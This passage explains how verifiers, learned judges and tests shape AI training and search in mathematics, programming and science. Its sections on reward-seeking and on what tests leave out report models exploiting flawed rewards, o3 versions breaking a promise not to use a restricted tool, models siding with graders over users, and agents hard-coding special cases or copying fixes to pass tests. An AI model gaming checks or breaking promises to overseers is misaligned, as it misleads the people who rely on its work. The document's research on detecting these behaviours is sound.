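Few fields have a test as definite as Lean's. Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer, and both search and training steer a system towards whatever the verifier accepts. The table lists common verifiers, roughly from the most to the least reliable:

| Verifier | What acceptance shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The player won | Weaknesses that this opponent didn't exploit |
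| Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A difference between the formal statement and the intended one |
| Comparison with a known answer | The final answer is right | Faulty reasoning |
| Software tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| Simulator | The design works in the simulation | Differences between the simulation and reality |
| Marking scheme applied by a model | The model thinks the answer meets the listed criteria | Anything not on the list, and the model's own misreadings |
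| Learned judge | The answer resembles those that people preferred | Flaws that people overlooked or the judge never learned to recognise |

The order isn't strict, since an accurate simulator can be more reliable than a handful of software tests. One system can also use several verifiers. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), Tencent's Yuanbao team describes a system that compares answers exactly where it can, runs programs against tests, and uses trained models for the rest. For web searches, the trained model gives each response a score r. It learns from pairs of responses with a label for the better one, and estimates the chance that A is better than B as

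1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. That preference may or may not depend on whether the response is accurate.

### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a program keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If a share p of all attempts is correct, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

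p / [p + 0.02 (1 − p)]

With p at 5%, 1,000 attempts contain 50 correct answers, which all pass, and 950 wrong ones, of which 19 pass. An accepted answer is therefore right 72% of the time (50 out of 69). With p at 0.1%, 100 correct answers and 1,998 wrong ones pass out of 100,000 attempts, so an accepted answer is right only 5% of the time. More sampling makes the program more likely to find an answer it accepts, but does not change either percentage. For accepted answers to be right 95% of the time on the harder problem, the verifier could accept no more than about one in every 19,000 wrong answers.

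A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If each check accepts 2% of wrong answers, the two together would accept 0.04%, and the accepted answer to the harder problem would be right 71% of the time. If both checks accept the same wrong answers, the second adds nothing. Voting among the accepted answers can also help. If the 1,998 wrong answers were spread evenly over 50 possibilities, each would appear about 40 times and the right answer 100 times.

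Across a set of problems, repeated attempts can make the results less reliable. Suppose a model solves 50 problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and can't solve another 50 at all. With the same verifier, and stopping at the first accepted answer, it would on average get these results:

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 88 |
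| 10 | 42 | 13 | 45 |
| 100 | 46 | 47 | 7 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds four right answers and 34 wrong ones, because most of the problems still unanswered after 10 attempts are ones the model can't solve. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop long before 100 attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They let language models resample short programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked the accepted programs with a larger set of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong, so a weak model could not match a sufficiently strong model's single attempt, however many attempts it made. When they counted a wrong program as worse than no program, the best number of attempts was sometimes below ten. The size of the effect depends on the tests,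 and the ordinary tests they used were known to cover too few cases.

False acceptances do more lasting damage in training, because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. On a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, 95% of the solutions this verifier rewards would be wrong, and training would make the model more likely to produce such wrong solutions. Verifiers therefore need to be most accurate on the hard problems that a model could learn the most from.

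### Over-optimising a learned reward

The 2% in these calculations stays fixed however hard the system searches. A learned judge can do worse, because choosing the highest-scoring answer also selects for answers the judge overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. When the language model wrote n answers and the small reward model picked the best, the true score followed

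R = d (α − βd), where d = √[ln n − (n − 1)/n]

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 150, and 0.81 for the best of 10,000. The small reward model's own score keeps rising as the number of answers grows. With reinforcement learning, the true score rose and fell in a similar way, with ln d replacing the second d in the formula. Larger reward models trained on more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the true score fell.

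The stand-in for human judgement was a neural network, so the exact curves may not apply to people's preferences. But developers have met the same problem in practice. In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rewards from a preference model only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead the model being trained to exploit flaws in those rewards.

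### What Lean leaves for people to check

Lean can't detect that someone has formalised the wrong question. The four questions that mathematicians applied to the Riemann proof come from Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Each covers a different way in which AI-written Lean code can fall short:

1. *Does the formal statement match the informal one?* If a translator writes a theorem about every natural number smaller than 0, no such number exists, and Lean will accept any claim about it. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions.
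2. *Does the code compile?* Anyone can test this by running it. Compiling is not enough, though, because Lean only gives a warning when a file contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.
3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* A file can add an assumption or change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. A program called comparator checks for this by comparing the result with a trusted copy of the statement.
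4. *Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?* Independently written checkers make this less likely, because they would have to share the bug.

The first question matters for OpenAI's October results. About 290 of them came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard that theHigherGeometer quotes. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers but had not claimed that it stated their main theorems. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code, so they don't count against Lean.

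Checking that the formal statement matches the original was easier for the Riemann proof, because Mathlib already had a statement of the hypothesis. New conjectures often have none. Bugs in Lean are rarer than mistranslations, but they do happen. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, according to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

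### Rewards for open-ended work

Medical advice, essays and proofs in ordinary prose have no exact checker, so developers have tried to build graders for them. A common approach is to write a marking scheme for each question and have a language model apply it. The reward is the share of the available marks that the answer earns:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: advising emergency care (weight 5), listing warning signs (3) and using plain language (2). An answer that meets the first and third earns 0.7. Small questions are easier for the grading model than one overall judgement, but an answer gets no credit for anything the criteria leave out.

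Gunjal and colleagues (2025) tested such schemes in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their best method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with training on a single overall mark from a judge model. HealthBench also uses a model to apply a marking scheme, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to satisfy this kind of grader. The gain was much smaller on the science questions, which have fixed answers and so avoid this problem.

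A fixed grader becomes less useful as the model it trains improves or finds the grader's weak points, so developers can train the two together. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) did this for proofs written in ordinary prose. Experts first scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a language model learned to predict the scores and list the errors. That model could earn its reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score but inventing the errors, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real. After DeepSeek added this check to the reward, the checking model's average rating of the error reports' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

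The grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each one, used the combined verdicts as new training examples, and trained the grader again. With a large amount of test-time compute, the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. A learned grader can therefore support training on long proofs without Lean. But the method began with expert marks, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct, whereas experts would find it harder to agree on marks for an essay.

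Aggregating a model's answers removes the need for a separate grader. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question many times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the attempts that matched it. Training on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers roughly tripled a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those problems. The method works only if the most common answer is usually right. When it is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. The model also came from the family whose mathematics scores rose even with random rewards, so voting may not account for the whole gain.

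### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A model can give good answers because it is trying to do what its developers intended, or because it has worked out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on it, while *reward-hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can do either without the other. For example, a reward-seeking model might refrain from cheating only because it expects the grader to detect it.

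To tell the two motives apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, took two copies of a model and trained each on made-up articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

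grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the user prefers them)

If one copy used comprehensions in 70% of cases and the other in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A single copy would not be enough, because reading about comprehensions might make a model use them more. Putting the claim in the prompt would not work well either, because models often suspect a test. One model chose the user's preference because it thought graders would reward that.

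The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and an invented EU regulation, the gap changed little.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

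| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. They also trained three models, each to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

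This is good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to its grader during that run, but the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, in which the effect did not appear. The two models were trained differently, so this result doesn't refute the findings on o3, but it does show that RLVR doesn't always produce an effect that the method can detect.

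### Whether broader training favours reward-seeking

A habit can spread in training even if no reward targets it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, such as agreeing with the user, the change in its average level T after one update is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

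Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain probability. Suppose 20% of answers have a trait, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and the probability of the rest by 0.95. The share with the trait rises to 24%, whether or not the trait helped to earn the reward.

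A test of the equation used a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt mentioned another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely matched this change in behavior. Since the reward was perfectly accurate, even a perfect verifier doesn't prevent a model from learning a bad habit that coincides with correct answers in training.

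Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards and does that, could spread in the same way, and more varied training might make this more likely. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut to a high reward. Each shortcut helps in only 1% of the training, but reward-seeking can help in all of it. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a simple mathematical model, where enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

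*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because the versions compared differ in how much training they had, not in how varied it was.

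Careful reasoning and a real effort to follow instructions also work across many tasks, so the same pressure could favour them. Adding more tasks can't separate these strategies from reward-seeking if they all earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour only where the grader is wrong or absent, and in those cases developers can't use the reward to correct the behaviour.

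## Programming

Running a short program thousands of times takes very little computing, so a system learning to program can practise nearly as freely as one learning chess. The verifier is the weak point, because tests cover only part of what people want from software and usually leave out more as the software gets larger.

### Writing a sorting routine as a game

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind (2023) introduced, is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in programming. It learned to write short sorting routines in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. DeepMind set this up as a game for one player:

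- *State:* the instructions written so far, and the contents of the processor's memory and registers after running them.
- *Move:* adding one more instruction.
- *Reward:* a score for sorting the test inputs correctly and for running fast.

AlphaDev, like AlphaZero, used a network to supply the policy and value estimates for a tree search. Its routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-written version, and a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* reports that sorting four whole numbers took 1.96 nanoseconds instead of 5.43. The time saved fell to about 10% for 16 numbers and 1% for 262,144.

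Tests can completely specify the task of sorting three numbers. If a routine only compares and moves numbers, its behaviour depends only on their order, and three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties. A routine that passes all 13 tests is correct. Speed also gives a graded score, which TTT-Discover later used when it applied test-time training to GPU programs. Most software has no complete list of test cases and no single number to improve.

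### Choosing among a million programs

Programming contests describe each problem in prose, give a few example tests and judge submissions with hidden tests. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) wrote up to a million complete programs for a problem without tree search, using a language model trained mainly to imitate existing programs. It discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by their outputs on further inputs, and submitted up to ten programs from different groups.

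*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) examines whether a model can learn to do this selection itself. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants earn partial credit for solving subtasks.

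For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. A procedure designed by OpenAI's staff ran them on 256 inputs that the model had generated, grouped programs with identical outputs, and ranked the groups using a learned score and the number of failed tests. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3 and used a much simpler rule, submitting the 50 out of 1,024 attempts at each problem that had used the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 points.

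| Model | Submissions per problem | Selection | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Procedure designed by people | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Attempts with the most computation | 395.64 |

The third row shows that o1-ioi had written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but its selection procedure recovered only 57 of the 206 points that random selection lost. o3 did more of the checking while it was working on an answer. On some problems, it wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. OpenAI had not programmed it to do this.

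The comparison shows that a model can reach gold-medal level without an elaborate selection procedure, but it does not rule out that such a procedure would have helped o3. Compared with the other model, o3 also had more reinforcement learning and newer training data, although that data ended before the contest.

Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, better separate the effects of training and selection. Extra training on programming raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2,092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214. The public tests, the simplest check, provided 285 of the 407 points that selection added. o3 reached a rating of 2,724.

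### Contest results since o3

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main contest for university teams. The best team at its 2025 World Finals solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models solved all 12, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

Much smaller models soon matched some of these results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters also solved ten of the 12 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. That many attempts could bring a team a large penalty, because the contest adds 20 minutes to its time for every wrong submission on a problem it eventually solves.

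Hand-designed selection procedures have continued to help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems by grouping and ranking large numbers of programs from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

The same NVIDIA group later measured how much each part of a system contributed. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) started from a model with 30 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 1.2 million solutions by DeepSeek V4 Flash, including the reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for anything else.

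Finally, they added a search called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, and GenCorrect submits ten that differ from each other as much as possible. The model receives the score for each subtask before the next round. The five rounds use all 50 submissions that the rules allow.

| Stage | Score on IOI 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | |
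| After imitation | 280 | +150 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | +11 |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | +177 |

A gold medal required 438.3 points. Reinforcement learning added little here. When Ficek and colleagues applied it directly to the original model for 30 steps, the score rose only to about 149. They suggest that too few problems gave GRPO a mix of successes and failures to compare, and that a single reward was too little feedback on attempts of up to 255,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning may still be important in programming, because the imitated solutions came from a reasoning model that had probably acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning.

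GenCorrect helped less on the 2025 ICPC problems, where it raised the average number solved from 8.6 to 9.4. ICPC judges only accept or reject a program, whereas the model can see from the IOI's subtask scores which parts of a problem it has solved.

In August 2026, the group ran a larger model, specially prepared for the contest, on the new IOI problems before their public release. The model worked under the same time, submission and internet restrictions as the contestants, but the organisers did not supervise the run. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on a set of IOI problems.

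### Turning repositories into training tasks

Contest problems come with a precise statement and a thorough set of hidden tests. Most programming work consists of changing an existing repository, a collection of files that may run to millions of lines, in response to a loosely worded request. Researchers can turn the history of open-source projects into tasks with an automatic reward:

1. Find a past change that fixed a reported problem and came with new tests.
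2. Restore the repository to its state just before the change, inside a *sandbox*. This is an isolated environment with the right version of every library the code needs.
3. Confirm that the new tests fail before the change and pass after it.
4. Give an agent the problem report, but not the fix or the new tests, and let it read, edit and run the code.
5. Run the tests. The reward is 1 if the new tests pass and no older test has stopped passing, and 0 otherwise.

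If a coding agent's sandbox still contains the project's later history, the agent can copy the real fix. If a test gives different results on different runs, the reward becomes partly random. Even in contest programming, Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems but kept only the 3,219 whose tests were reliable and fast enough for reinforcement learning.

*SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a model for writing a change similar to the developer's, without running any code. This allows training on changes that have no tests, and it gives partial credit, but similarity is a poor measure of correctness. Suppose a developer's corrected line is `if n >= 0:`, where n is an integer. A common measure of similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two lines. By this measure, the equivalent line `if n > -1:` scores 0.80, while `if n <= 0:`, which does almost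 the opposite, scores 0.90.

Rewards from tests have produced clear gains. DeepSWE, an open agent from 2025, was built from an existing 32-billion-parameter model and trained only by reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 repository tasks. It was evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened to exclude vague descriptions and tests that reject correct solutions. Training raised its score from 23% to 42%, and choosing the best of 16 attempts raised it to 59%.

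OpenAI's models also improved at repository work without a special search procedure. An early version of o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI attributes this to much more training compute, but the models may have differed in other ways. o1 scored only three points higher than its predecessor, o1-preview, on a set of 65 larger projects from the company HackerRank. These projects had no public tests that a selection procedure could use. Leading models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, so the benchmark can measure little further progress.

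### What the tests leave out

Longer tasks make the reward rarer. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in 12% of attempts, but a 50-step task in only 0.5%. With 16 attempts at the longer task, there is a 92% chance that none earns a reward. Agents can notice and correct mistakes, so real success rates fall more slowly. Longer attempts also take more time, so developers can run fewer of them on the same computers. Rewarding intermediate steps is no easier than in mathematics, because there may be many ways to reach a good solution in a large repository.

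Tests also miss failures that nobody thought to check for. Suppose a shop's website calculates tax incorrectly for orders with a discount, and the new test uses an order of £100 with 10% off. An agent can earn the full reward by fixing the calculation or by adding a special case for £90. More tests make the shortcut harder, but someone has to write them.

Some qualities of code, such as how easy it is to change, don't show up when the program runs. An agent could fix a tax calculation in the one function that every page uses, or paste a corrected copy into each of 12 pages. Both versions work, so training gives them the same reward. If the tax rate changes a year later, someone has to edit one function in the first version and 12 in the second, and may miss one. Experienced programmers can often recognise the problem by reading the code, so a developer could add a model that judges quality.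 That would bring back the weaknesses of a learned judge, and programmers disagree about good design much more than about whether a test passed.

### From tests to proofs

Formal verification replaces tests with a proof that covers every input. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

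The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can run for years and still try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 MB. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and that the work took a few weeks.

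OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives the total length as about 180 million lines of Rocq. It also says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

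Within their limits, these proofs are much stronger evidence than any number of passed tests. The limits are substantial, though:

| The proofs establish | They leave open |
|---|---|
| No crash from the 239 entry points | Bugs in code that those entry points never reach |
| Normal exit for every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Safety of the compiled program, including any errors the compiler introduced | The same library compiled for a different kind of processor |
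| Correct behaviour of memory | Wrong results that don't cause a crash |
| Safety in a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor | Differences between the model and real machines, including faulty hardware |
| Safety of a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in | Several threads running at once, or libraries loaded while the program runs |

Many personal computers and servers use x86, a more complicated processor design than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. Zellic and V12 produced the proof by combining AI models with expert guidance, and they believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

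Proving that a program gives the right results requires a precise description of those results, which some software has. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. For an interpreter that runs part of the Python language, Claude had to work from a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof couldn't show whether that description was accurate, so the developers compared the interpreter with the standard one on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest involved known edge cases.

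In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing specifications and choosing realistic models have become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this view, but other projects support it. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents prove 22 theorems about parts of a compression library over 1,595 sessions. People controlled the specifications and approved every change to them. The work also exposed a case involving empty input where the C language does not define what the program should do.

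AI can help with specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a Lean benchmark. Those problems are short and have clear descriptions, which a customer's request for new software usually lacks.

Training could also reward proofs, which would let through far fewer incorrect programs than tests do. The choice of theorem would then matter even more. A program that exits immediately never crashes, so a model rewarded only for proving that its programs are safe could learn to remove the features that people wanted.

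## Science: problems a program can score and problems that need experiments

Some scientific problems are as easy to practise on as programming, because a computer can score an attempted solution in seconds or minutes. Others depend on slow, noisy experiments, which may measure only part of what the scientist wants to know. Reinforcement learning and search have set records on problems a computer can score, while AI has mostly helped to propose candidates for people to test on problems that need experiments.

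### From a matrix game to evolving programs

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, into a single-player game. The usual method takes eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

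In AlphaTensor's game, the position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes what the algorithm still has to compute. Each move subtracts a simpler array that corresponds to one multiplication, and loses the player one point. The game ends when only zeros remain, so the shortest game gives the algorithm with the fewest multiplications. AlphaTensor used a neural network and tree search like AlphaZero's, and found a 47-move solution for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Reaching zero proves that the algorithm works for every pair of matrices, so the reward is as reliable as a win at chess.

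AlphaTensor's developers had to invent a game for one problem. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on any problem for which someone can write a scoring program. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A Gemini language model proposes changes to them.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores the result.
4. The database stores the program with its score, and the best programs seed later prompts.

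The language model's weights never change, so all the progress accumulates in the database. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs.

### Searching for scientific software

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Google system that searches a tree of programs. Each position in the tree is a complete program, and each move is a rewrite by a language model. The system runs and scores the new program, then uses a version of AlphaZero's selection rule to decide which program to rewrite next. It can go back to an old branch when the newest programs stop improving. The model's prompt can also contain a research idea, such as a summary of a published method.

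Aygün and colleagues call a task *scorable* if a program can measure the quality of a solution, usually by its fit to existing observations. They developed the system on 16 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, where it clearly beat the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same approach without a tree. Then they tried six scientific tasks:

| Task | Comparison | Result of the search |
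|---|---|---|
| Combining data on single cells from different laboratories | Best published method on a public leaderboard | Score 14% higher |
| Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US | Official combined forecast, average error score 29 | 26 |
| Labelling every pixel of satellite images | Best earlier paper, overlap with the true labels 0.762 | 0.82 |
| Predicting the activity of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish | Video model that trained for 36 hours on 16 GPUs | Lower error after less than two hours on one older GPU |
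| Forecasting time series from 28 datasets | Leaderboard of 18 May 2025 | Better than the entries at that date |
| Evaluating 19 difficult integrals kept out of the search | Standard Python function, none correct | 17 correct to within 3% |

In the single-cell work, the search raised its score on the 429th attempt by combining two published methods, ComBat and BBKNN. ComBat removes differences that affect a whole dataset, and BBKNN links each cell to similar cells in every dataset. The search applied ComBat's correction before BBKNN's linking. Aygün and colleagues then added the ComBat step to the published version of BBKNN by hand, and it improved too. They also asked for programs combining each of the 55 possible pairs of 11 methods, and 24 of these programs scored higher than both of the methods they combined.

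*Nature* published the paper in May 2026, and its *Peer Review File* contains some sharp objections. One referee noted that five of the six tasks were predictive modelling and thought the results showed good engineering, not scientific discovery. Another wanted a comparison with independent attempts of the same total cost, and with AlphaEvolve on AlphaEvolve's own problems. A third questioned the single-cell benchmark because some of its cell types come from other models' output, and because a program that removes differences between datasets may also remove real biological differences between patients.

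Brenner and colleagues replied that their main contribution was the range of the results, not the algorithm. They also described newer work on cosmic strings, hypothetical defects in space left over from the early universe. The system looked for an exact formula for an integral that people had solved only approximately. The score was how closely a proposed formula matched numerical calculations for random inputs. This is a good example of how a program can score answers to a theoretical problem, but someone had to think of the score first.

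After the replies, one referee still recommended rejection, partly because the time-series comparison used an old leaderboard. Another found the released code too generic to reproduce the experiments. A third thought that applying the algorithm to new problems was enough.

Forecasts of the future avoid one weakness of these benchmarks, because nobody can tune a program to data that don't exist yet. In Google's announcement *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report that the system's forecasts of US hospital admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus, have consistently ranked at or near the top of public leaderboards. These rankings are better evidence of practical value than the retrospective COVID-19 test, although forecasting admissions doesn't explain how a disease spreads.

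### Training on the one problem that matters

AlphaEvolve and Google's tree search can show their language model an earlier success, but they don't train the model on it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains the model during the search. The training uses the problem itself, rather than variants of it as in AlphaProof.

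TTT-Discover starts with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and runs 50 rounds of four steps:

1. *Choosing.* It picks eight earlier solutions as starting points.
2. *Attempting.* From each starting point, the model produces 64 attempts, each with its reasoning and a piece of code.
3. *Scoring.* A program checks each solution and gives it a numerical score, or 0 if it is invalid.
4. *Training.* An update to a small set of added weights makes the best attempts more likely.

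A run therefore makes 50 × 512 = 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. At the end, the researchers keep the best solution and no longer need the trained model. Since they are looking for a record, the training should aim for one excellent attempt, even if all the others fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximises the average reward, because people will use the finished policy many times.

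TTT-Discover instead maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts from a given starting point, and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose a cautious approach always scores 1, while a risky one scores 2 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. The cautious approach has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. With β = 1, J also favours it, at 1 against 0.49. With β = 5, however, J is 5 for the cautious approach and 7.7 for the risky one, so training moves towards the risk.

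A large β can make training unstable at the start, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting point, according to how far the update would move the policy.

The choice of starting points uses a rule adapted from AlphaZero's:

score(s) = Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher by reward, n(s) counts how often the search has expanded s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c is a constant. The main change from AlphaZero is that Q(s) is the highest reward that any attempt starting from s has reached, rather than the average. An average makes sense when an opponent can choose a damaging reply, but here a starting point that led to nine failures and one record is worth trying again.

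### Records in four fields

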